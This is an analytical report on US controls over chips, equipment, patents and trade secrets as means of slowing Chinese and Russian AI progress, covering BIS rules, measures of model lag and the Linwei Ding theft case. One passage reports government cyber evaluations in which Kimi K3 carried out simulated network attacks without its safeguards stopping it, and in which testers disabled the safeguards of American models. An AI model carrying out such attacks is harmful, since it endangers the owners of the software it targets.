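# Controls on Intellectual Property, Technology Transfer, Equipment and Chemicals as a Means of Slowing AGI Progress in China and Russia

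## The controls and what they act on

The United States and some of its allies restrict what China and Russia can buy, license, learn and copy in artificial intelligence (AI). Western states similarly withheld technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. In October 2022 US rules began to target the computing power behind advanced AI, and later rules and orders covered the models themselves. The official justification is national security. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the larger aim is to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models, the most capable models of their day.

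Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay hostile to the controls, traces them to a belief in Washington that whichever country reaches AGI first wins. Definitions of AGI vary, and there is no agreed test for whether it has been reached. Officials therefore restrict things they can define, such as chips above a performance score, particular machines and named companies.

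### The inputs to advanced AI

Developing an advanced model requires computing power, algorithms, data and skilled people. Computing power, or compute, comes from thousands of specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Algorithms are the mathematical methods by which a model learns from data. Skilled people matter partly because they have tacit knowledge, the know-how that documents do not fully record.

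US policy has concentrated on compute. *Beyond Chips*, a think-tank analysis from American Action Forum, gives the usual reason for this: China is strong in data, manufacturing and human capital, while compute is scarce and depends on a supply chain that a few countries dominate. It cites figures that attribute 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025 to American firms, and 67 per cent to Nvidia alone. These figures appear to count chips by the company that designed them, and Nvidia sells most of its chips to others, so they measure dependence on American designs better than they measure who holds the hardware. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China together hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

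Nvidia's engineers design a typical AI chip with specialised software. Nvidia sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, which is usually TSMC in Taiwan for the most advanced processors. TSMC builds the circuits on silicon wafers with machines and chemicals from several countries. American Action Forum credits the United States with 41 per cent of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and Europe and Japan with 24 per cent each. The chemicals include photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which a machine prints the circuit pattern. A packaging company then joins the processor to fast memory and tests it. A data-centre operator installs the chip in a server and either uses it or rents time on it to customers, who may be in another country.

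A Chinese company that designs its own AI chip still depends on this chain, because it needs a foundry, and a foundry inside China needs the same kinds of machines. Nearly nine-tenths of those machines, measured by value added, come from the United States, Europe and Japan.

The path of a model begins with code and data. Developers run the code over the data on thousands of chips, often for months, and end up with model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, given enough chips. Foreign material can enter at almost any point:

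- published research and open-source code, before training starts;
- engineers who studied or worked abroad;
- rented chips in another country's data centre;
- the outputs of a rival's model, which a developer can use as training data;
- open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and adapt.

Very little of this has to be physically shipped. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) points out that a snippet of training code can contain a mathematical idea that significantly improves a model's performance.

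### Rights, knowledge, work and goods

A state can withhold a legal right, a piece of knowledge, a person's work or a physical good. Different bodies of law govern them.

| What the state restricts | Example | Main bodies of law | How the restriction works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal right | A patent on a chip structure | Intellectual property law | The owner can sue over unlicensed use in the country that granted the patent |
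| Knowledge | A chip design, a production recipe, model weights | Export control; trade secret law | The holder may need a licence to disclose it; the owner or the state can pursue a thief |
| A person's work | An engineer's job at a chip factory | Immigration law; export control | The state refuses a visa, or forbids certain work for certain employers |
| A physical good | An AI chip, an etching machine, a photoresist | Export control; sanctions | The seller needs a licence to ship, or may not deal with the buyer at all |

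How much a refusal keeps from a rival depends on what is refused. Refusing to license a patent does not keep the invention secret, because the patent office publishes it. Knowledge is hard to take back, since a stolen file works as well as the original. An engineer who changes employer brings skills that no file contains and can teach them to colleagues. Machines are the easiest to withhold because they have to cross a border, they wear out, and their owners often depend on the supplier for parts and repairs.

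A foreign buyer can acquire a company's patents, designs, staff and equipment in one transaction, so governments also screen foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews such deals.

Three US departments administer the rest of the controls, according to Cremean. The Treasury runs sanctions against particular parties, and can freeze a company's assets or bar Americans from trading with it. The State Department licenses arms exports, including AI inside weapons. The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), controls dual-use items under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These are civilian products with military uses, and they include most commercial AI.

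### The terms of export control

Most of the controls on AI are in the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes and enforces. Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip can illustrate nearly all of the regulations' terminology.

In these regulations, an item is any good, software or technology. The H200 chip is an item, and the Commerce Control List describes chips of its class under the code 3A090. Technology has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. It is the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so the H200's design files are technology.

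An export licence is government permission to send or disclose an item. BIS can require one because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it. Cremean notes that the last two grounds apply even to US products that are not on the control list.

BIS now uses licences to set conditions on sales of the H200 to China. It used to review applications under a presumption of denial, but a rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved the H200 and weaker chips to case-by-case review from 15 January 2026, for direct exports from the United States. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and that its shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips. The exporter must also list remote users with links to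 any of eight places, including China and Russia. The presumption of denial still applies to re-exports of the H200 to China from third countries.

This treatment has an upper limit of 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP) and a cap on memory bandwidth. TPP combines the number of operations a chip performs per second with the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 16,000, based on an estimate reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) that 750 of them total 12 million.

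TSMC manufactures the H200 in Taiwan, where US law would not ordinarily apply. But the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of US technology, software or major plant equipment. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that the goods need not contain any American parts. A Taiwanese foundry that uses American machines to make an advanced AI processor for a Chinese customer may therefore need US government permission.

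A deemed export happens without anything leaving the country. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa reads controlled production specifications for the H200 in a Californian office, the law treats that as an export to China. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* covers technology and source code, but not object code, the compiled form that machines run. Stanford's *Deemed Export* (2021), a guide for its researchers, lists the ways a release can occur: visual inspection, conversation, or practice under the guidance of someone who knows the technology. If the engineer becomes a permanent resident, the rule no longer applies, because the Bureau's *Deemed Exports* exempts permanent residents, citizens and certain protected persons.

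The Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, and BIS usually refuses the licence. In December 2024 BIS added 140 names, most of them Chinese, for their role in advanced chipmaking or their support for China's military. A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary with a different name. To stop this, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule that November. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects the suspension to a trade truce in which China suspended its own limits on rare earth exports.

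The regulations do not cover published information, apart from some encryption code. They also exclude fundamental research, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* define by whether the researchers intend to publish it, so research can qualify even if no journal accepts it. A paper describing a better way to train models on H200s needs no licence, whoever reads it. Under a note to the Bureau's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the exclusion does not cover controlled technology that a laboratory receives in order to do the research. Even so, it leaves a large part of the algorithmic input to AI outside export law, and Cremean concludes that open-source models are outside it too.

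### US policy from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised these controls a year later and changed the performance thresholds for chips.

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration added two measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and packaging companies to make new checks on the advanced chips they handle. The far more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and controlled the weights of certain advanced models under a new code, 4E091.

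The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, though many accounts treat the announcement as the end of the rule. Morrison Foerster describes continuing uncertainty over which parts still applied. The government also tightened and then loosened its controls on chips. In April 2025 it stopped exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to fit the earlier limits, and in January 2026 it opened the stronger H200 to case-by-case review.

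In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. On 19 November 2026, BIS introduced a rule on remote access. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

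The November text uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) shows that the term also covers systems that recommend products to shoppers. Its use does not indicate whether anyone has built AGI.

These reversals come easily because the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS change its rules without advance notice or public comment. BIS can therefore close loopholes quickly, but it can also remove a control before it has delayed anyone. American Action Forum describes four bills as pending in Congress, one of which would write limits on the most advanced chips into statute.

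### China and Russia as AI developers

Woodward and Rogoyski count only the United States and China as producers of frontier models, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba now lead in open-weight releases. In a British and American government test in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. However, the test measured only cyber skills, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards.

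Russia has its own developers, notably the state-controlled bank Sber and the internet company Yandex, but it is not one of Woodward and Rogoyski's two producer states. It faces the November 2026 rule on the same terms as China, in addition to the much wider sanctions that followed its 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

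## What it means to slow a rival state

People who disagree about whether AI controls work often have different aims in mind. A government might want to stop a rival from ever building a certain kind of system, or only to delay it. It might settle for raising the rival's costs. Or it might accept that the rival will have a good model and try to limit deployment, meaning how many users and machines the rival can run the model for.

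A control can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Suppose a Chinese developer is short of chips and puts nearly all of them into training. It may match the frontier on schedule but have too few chips left to serve its customers. The control would then have limited deployment without delaying development. If the developer publishes the weights, others can supply the chips to run the model. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on cloud-based H200 chips and the newer B200 (CAISI, 2026).

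Extra costs are harder to see from outside. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a congressional committee, Chan (2026) describes Chinese foundries making advanced chips with older machines, which wastes more of each wafer and raises the cost per chip. Yet CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven tests. The controls may not have raised costs by much, DeepSeek's designs may be efficient enough to offset the extra cost, or DeepSeek may accept thin margins.

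Chan thinks controls have slowed China's progress but doubts they will halt it in the long run. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the purpose of US chip policy as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time to advance its own.

### Measuring the lag

Lag is the time by which a rival's best AI system trails the world's best on the same measure. The simplest way to calculate it is to find the first model from the leading country that scored at least as high as the rival's new model and count the months between the two releases.

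Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3. The first American model to score higher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so Kimi K3 trailed by about 4.4 months. But Epoch gives that score a 90 per cent confidence interval of 154.7 to 159.7. The lag would be about seven months at the bottom of that range, where the American match is a model from December 2025, and under three months at the top, where the match is a model from late April.

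In an earlier comparison, covering models up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that Kimi K3 may have closed this gap, partly because it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in one widely used ranking. But by then Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models than Opus 4.8. A four-month gap is at the low end of Epoch AI's earlier range, so the change is smaller than the headline implies.

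CAISI borrows its method from school examinations. Item response theory gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance that a model solves a task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task has an even chance. On the scale that CAISI publishes, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, which works out at about 14 times the odds. Where DeepSeek's model would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

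CAISI used the same approach in July for a model from another Chinese developer, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has made a narrower comparison. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyber skills, and compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The results for 2026 vary a good deal:

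| Chinese model | Source of the figure | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | DeepSeek's own results, as CAISI reads them | Tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | CAISI | Five fields, including cyber and mathematics | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI | Overall capability | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
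| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Calculated from Epoch AI's scores | General index | About 4.4 months |

Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag differ, at two months and eight, because they use different tests. CAISI's figure deserves more trust than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of them are unpublished, so a developer is unlikely to have trained on the answers. Epoch's scores also put the model's lag at between eight and nine months. However, China had a better model that week. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, trailed by only five months on Epoch's scores, so one company's lag can easily overstate the country's.

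An overall index can also miss the ability that a government cares about most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, but it describes a wide gap in one dangerous skill. The assessors gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The leading American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any program on the target, while Kimi K3 turned none. This was a single benchmark, and the assessors could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it.

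Score gaps can mislead in the other direction. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best Chinese model only 2.7 per cent behind the best American one. That figure cannot be converted into months, and a small gap may only mean that the test was too easy. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 100 and 97 per cent on a mathematics contest, but 78 and 44 per cent on an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages.

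None of these figures measures the effect of a control, which is the difference between the actual lag and the lag that would have existed without the control. Nobody can observe the second lag, so a steady seven months might mean that the controls achieved nothing, or that they held back a rival who would otherwise have caught up. Spending also affects China's lag, some of which would probably exist even if every chip were freely for sale. Chan notes that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

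### A worked example

According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained about 14 index points a year since September 2024. Suppose that a rival trails by four months, which at this rate is 4.7 points. A control then cuts the rival's rate of progress by 25 per cent, to 10.5 points a year, and lasts for two years. If the frontier starts at 100, the scores are:

| | Frontier | Rival | Gap in points | Lag |
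|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 95.3 | 4.7 | 4 months |
| After one year | 114 | 105.8 | 8.2 | 7 months |
| After two years | 128 | 116.3 | 11.7 | 10 months |

The control has added six months to the rival's lag, which is 25 per cent of 24 months. Whatever the frontier's speed, the added lag equals the proportional cut in the rival's speed multiplied by the time the cut lasts. A 10 per cent cut would take five years to add as much. If the control stays in place after the second year, the rival will need another 13 months to reach the frontier's present score, because it will still be progressing slowly.

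The gap can also shrink after a control ends. Suppose a one-year control sets the rival back three months, or 3.5 points. If the rival then progresses 10 per cent faster than the frontier, perhaps because it has built its own chip industry, it gains 1.4 points a year on the leader and recovers the loss in two and a half years. At that pace, it would also close the original four-month gap in a little over three more years. The delay would still have been real, but its importance would depend on what happened while it lasted.

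The 25 per cent is only an illustration. A quarter fewer chips need not mean a quarter less progress, since a developer can drop its least promising experiments first. Progress is also uneven, so converting points into months is risky. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models since January 2026 have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. At a steady 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months. The lag can also shrink without any change in China if the frontier slows. Chan points to a growing shortage of electricity for American data centres, which could have that effect.

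A rival can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. Epoch estimates that progress ran at six points a year before the arrival of models that reason through a problem step by step. A seven-month lag equaled 3.5 points at that pace and equals about eight points now. If progress sped up again, the rival's models could fall further behind in ability even if a control added no months to the lag.

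### Five premises

The argument that controls can usefully delay a rival has five premises, and we can say what evidence would refute each one.

1. The rival depends on a foreign input. A frontier model that the rival trained without the input would refute this.
2. Other states can withhold the input. Smuggling or remote rental on a scale that met most of the rival's needs would refute this.
3. No substitute arrives in time. The substitute could be the rival's own product or a method that needs less of the input, but it would have to be good enough, and plentiful enough, before the delay had served its purpose.
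4. The loss outlasts the rival's adaptation. This fails if the rival afterwards outpaces the frontier and returns to its earlier lag, as in the second example above.
5. The time gained is worth the cost. This fails if nobody puts the time to use, or if the controls cost the countries that impose them more than the delay was worth.

A useful delay requires all five premises to hold. A government that only wants to raise a rival's costs can tolerate a substitute that is more expensive or worse than the original. One that wants to stop a rival needs the third and fourth premises to hold indefinitely, which is hard for any export control to achieve.

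The evidence will rarely be conclusive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) says that Z.ai built GLM-5, a capable coding model, entirely with Chinese chips, which seems to contradict the first premise. On Epoch's scores, GLM-5 trailed the American frontier by about ten months when it came out in February 2026. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released two weeks earlier, trailed by a little under six. If Brookings is right about the chips, China can build a good model without American hardware, but perhaps not one as close to the frontier. Two models are far too few to separate the effect of the chips from the other differences between the two companies.

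How well the first four premises hold varies from one input to another. The fifth turns mainly on what the delay is for.

### Whether the time is worth buying

The most ambitious case for delay concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that would substantially surpass people at all cognitive tasks. Brookings describes the argument without accepting it: if superintelligence is close, and only the best chips can produce it, holding China back for a few years would let American firms get there first and give the United States a permanent advantage. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman made a more conditional version of the argument in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. By Brookings' account, they said much depends on whether AI progress accelerates toward superintelligence or levels off for a long period. If it accelerates, they argued, rivals will struggle to imitate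 the technology quickly, and the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain as far as it can enforce them.

Reaching AGI first would not necessarily give a country a permanent advantage. To make a ten-month lead permanent, the country would have to use that time to do something its rival could not later copy or undo, and it is not obvious what that would be. A more modest use of the lead would be to slow down and test its systems more carefully. The country could do this without being overtaken, as long as the rival was not catching up by learning from the leader's work.

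Delay would help cyber defenders whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, which nobody can recall once they are released. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that frontier models may already be finding software vulnerabilities faster than organisations can fix them. UK AISI's figures imply that defenders have four to seven months between a closed model gaining a cyber skill and a downloadable model matching it. Another three months to fix vulnerabilities would be valuable whoever reaches AGI first.

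But this only works if defenders can use the closed models. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences for foreign users in June 2026, the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled its two most advanced models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The order was meant to protect security, but it took a defensive tool away from the people it was supposed to protect.

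In February 2026, Brookings disputed the idea that superintelligence is close, arguing that progress had levelled off and that language models were becoming commodities. If so, strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese competitors, for little benefit. The claim that progress had levelled off now looks wrong, since Epoch's frontier score rose by 6.3 points between 5 February and 9 June 2026, somewhat faster than its usual rate of 14 a year. But rising scores do not show that superintelligence is near, and the argument that controls achieve little if it is distant still holds. The further away superintelligence is, the less a delay of a few months is worth, and the more time China has to recover from it.

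Chatham House objects to the focus on hardware, arguing that smuggling undermines the controls, that better algorithms now deliver much of the progress, and that countries benefit from AI by spreading it through their economies as well as by building the best model. The point about algorithms is weaker than it looks, because a developer with more chips can use the same efficient methods and get better results. DeepSeek's efficiency narrows the gap only while its methods are better than those of its American competitors. Chatham House disputes how to slow a rival more than whether to do so. It would keep controls on hardware but add limits on large training runs, on what users can ask advanced models to do, and on who can access them through the cloud.

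Chan questions whether China is in the race that these arguments assume. He told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. They want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services, and they value efficient, widely used models, though some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about building AGI. If Chan is right about the government, delaying AGI would deny Beijing something it does not especially want, and limiting deployment would hurt it more. But he also traces China's emphasis on efficiency partly to shortages of computing power and capital. Those priorities could change if the shortages ended, so they are a poor guide to what China would do with unlimited chips.

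Another worry is that denying technology to a rival makes it race harder. Chan's evidence supports this for chips. He says US controls from the first Trump administration onwards pushed Chinese leaders to prioritize self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and may speed up China's chip development in the medium and long term. He does not show that they also made Beijing pursue AGI more urgently, and his account of its goals suggests otherwise. The controls may instead make cooperation harder. Chan wants the two governments to consider common safety protocols and channels for sharing information about suspicious uses of AI, but Beijing may be less willing to discuss these with a government that is openly trying to hold it back.

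## Patents and trade secrets

A patent lets its owner sue anyone who uses an invention without permission, generally for 20 years from the date of the application. In return, the inventor must publicly explain how the invention works. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, and an engineer in Shanghai can then read it online, even if the owner never offers a licence.

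A US patent also applies only in the United States. If it covers a way of connecting AI chips, it gives its owner no rights over a data centre in China. For that, the owner needs a Chinese patent and has to enforce it in a Chinese court. Foreign companies do this, and some win, but a US government that used patents to slow Chinese AI would depend on Chinese judges to enforce them.

China's patent law lets the government license an invention to other users without the owner's consent in an emergency or when the public interest requires it. The TRIPS agreement, which sets minimum standards of intellectual property protection for members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), restricts such licences. For semiconductor technology, it allows them only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive behaviour.

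Article 73 of TRIPS offers a way around these limits. It allows a member to take any action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in a war or "other emergency in international relations". A WTO panel applied the article in 2020, after Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia had not prosecuted a pirate broadcaster copying a Qatari sports channel. The panel accepted that the two countries' broken relations were an emergency, and that this excused Saudi measures that kept the channel from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it found no plausible connection between the emergency and the failure to prosecute the pirate.

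If China suspended American patents on AI chips, it would therefore have to show a real emergency and some link to its security. It might succeed, since the United States defends its own chip controls under the matching exception for trade in goods and would struggle to argue for a narrow reading. Even if China lost, it could block the ruling by appealing it, because the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. Russia acted without a WTO panel ruling in 2022, when it cut to zero the compensation for patents that it used without consent from owners in "unfriendly" states.

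### Secrecy orders and import bans

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, US defence agencies review patent applications in sensitive fields. If an agency decides that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep it secret and grants no patent while the order is in force. An order lasts a year, and the office can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who ignores it risks up to two years in prison. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

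These orders apply only to inventions that somebody tries to patent, and they are slow by the standards of AI research. Google applied for a patent on the transformer, the design behind most language models, in May 2017, and its researchers described the design in a public paper the following month. The paper presented it as a new method for translating between languages, and an agency would have had about three weeks to recognise its importance. Google got the patent, but it has not stopped Chinese developers from building their models on transformers.

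A patent or trade secret owner who cannot stop copying in China may still be able to keep the copied product out of the United States. Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 lets the US International Trade Commission ban imports that infringe American patents or were made with stolen trade secrets, and customs officers then refuse the goods entry.

An import ban can keep goods made with a misappropriated trade secret out of the US, but it doesn't stop a company from using the secret in China. The American company Amsted had licensed its secret process for casting steel railway wheels to a Chinese manufacturer. A competitor, TianRui, hired nine of that manufacturer's employees. The US International Trade Commission concluded that TianRui had obtained the process through them, and banned imports of the wheels. TianRui objected that its conduct had taken place in China, but a US appeals court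 upheld the ban in 2011 because the commission was regulating imports, not conduct in China. TianRui could no longer sell the wheels to American railways, but it kept its factory and the employees who knew the process, and it could still supply railways in China.

Such a ban would affect an AI developer even less. If it copied an American design for networking chips, it would use the chips in its own data centre to train models, without shipping anything to the United States. It could still sell Americans access to the models over the internet, because the same court ruled in 2015 that Section 337 covers physical articles and not data sent electronically.

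### What trade-secret law requires

The owner of a trade secret never has to publish it. US law protects information that is valuable because other people do not know it and cannot easily work it out, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Trade secret law does not forbid independent discovery or reverse engineering, so a rival does not break it by buying a chip and taking it apart. Lohn (2026) says in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a congressional commission, that it is uncertain whether training a model on a competitor's outputs amounts to economic espionage.

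| Remedy | Who uses it | What they have to show | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | Federal prosecutors | The defendant knowingly took a secret to benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner | Up to 10 years in prison per count |
| Economic espionage | Federal prosecutors | The defendant knowingly took a secret, and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government, or an agent or body that it controls | Up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine per count |
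| Civil suit under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 | The owner | The defendant acquired, used or disclosed the secret improperly | A court order to stop, and damages |
| Sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA) | State Department and Treasury | A foreign party knowingly took part in, benefited from or supported a significant theft that threatens US security or the economy | Limits on finance, trade or investment |

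The two crimes differ mainly in the defendant's state of mind. Economic espionage does not require a foreign government to have ordered the theft, or even known about it. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* explains that the law's definition of a foreign government's "instrumentality" includes companies that the government substantially owns, sponsors or dominates. But a private Chinese company does not qualify merely because it is Chinese.

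Both crimes can cover conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if anyone does something in the United States to further the offence. Civil claims can reach just as far. In 2024 an appeals court let Motorola claim the profits that Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, had earned worldwide from stolen designs, because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. Collecting the money or arresting the thief is harder. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* notes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the people who stole or profited from a secret are overseas.

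Congress passed PAIPA partly to deal with this. The government can impose the sanctions without a trial, but it did not use the law until February 2026, more than three years after it took effect. The first targets were a Russian dealer in hacking tools and two of his companies. According to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), an employee of an American defence contractor had stolen eight methods of exploiting unpatched software flaws, and the dealer's business advertised such tools to customers that included the Russian government.

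### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its AI supercomputers. He became a permanent US resident in 2021, so the deemed export rule no longer applied to him, and what he did with Google's files fell mainly under trade-secret law.

Starting in May 2022, he pasted text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. By the spring of 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to government figures in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. More than 2,000 of the pages contained trade secrets. These covered the architecture of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, its custom network card, and the software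 that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A competitor could learn a good deal from them about how to build a large training cluster.

Meanwhile, a young Chinese company called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer in 2022, and the next year he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document from November 2023 that mentions the team's experience with Google's computing platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding also applied to a government talent scheme in Shanghai. Prosecutors alleged that while he was away promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his identity card at Google's office to make it look as if he was at work. In December 2023 he downloaded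 the files to his own computer and resigned less than two weeks later.

On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

Ding's espionage conviction lasted less than seven months. Judge Vince Chhabria had already rejected the argument that espionage requires a government sponsor, but he came to doubt that the prosecutors had proved Ding's intent. They had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their best evidence that he wanted to work with bodies controlled by the Chinese state came from September and October 2023. At a hearing in June, Courthouse News reported, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did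 months later.

The download in December 2023 came after Ding had approached those bodies, so it might have filled the gap. But the prosecutors had not presented it to the jury as a separate theft, and Chhabria would not let them change their case after the verdict. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and left the theft convictions in place. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It is harder to prove that a defendant with no clear plan meant to help a government, even if he later tries to.

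Chhabria was harsher at the sentencing on 1 September, when he called the theft systematic and brazen. He sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, fined him $25,000 and ordered him to pay Google about $189,000. The prison term was longer than the zero to six months recommended by the federal guidelines, but far shorter than the 70 months that prosecutors wanted, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. The guidelines depend heavily on financial loss, which is hard to establish when nobody has sold a product based on the secrets. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that the defence had argued at trial that there was no evidence of any commercial use.

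The Justice Department is appealing against the espionage acquittal, according to the Associated Press, and Ding is appealing against his conviction. The standard prosecutors must meet seems less demanding than The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* suggests. The appeals court will read the evidence in the government's favour and decide whether any rational jury could have convicted Ding, and it need not defer to Chhabria's ruling. If the government wins, the court can restore the jury's verdict without another trial.

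On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to the case under PAIPA: Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, two of MiraclePlus's investment funds and a company that one of the funds owns. PAIPA covers only thefts on or after 5 January 2023, so only the last few months of Ding's uploads clearly counted. The department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in the theft or benefited from it, and that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, said that the US government had not contacted it beforehand, and hoped to get the sanctions lifted through talks. China's commerce ministry responded to the sanctions by threatening unspecified "necessary measures".

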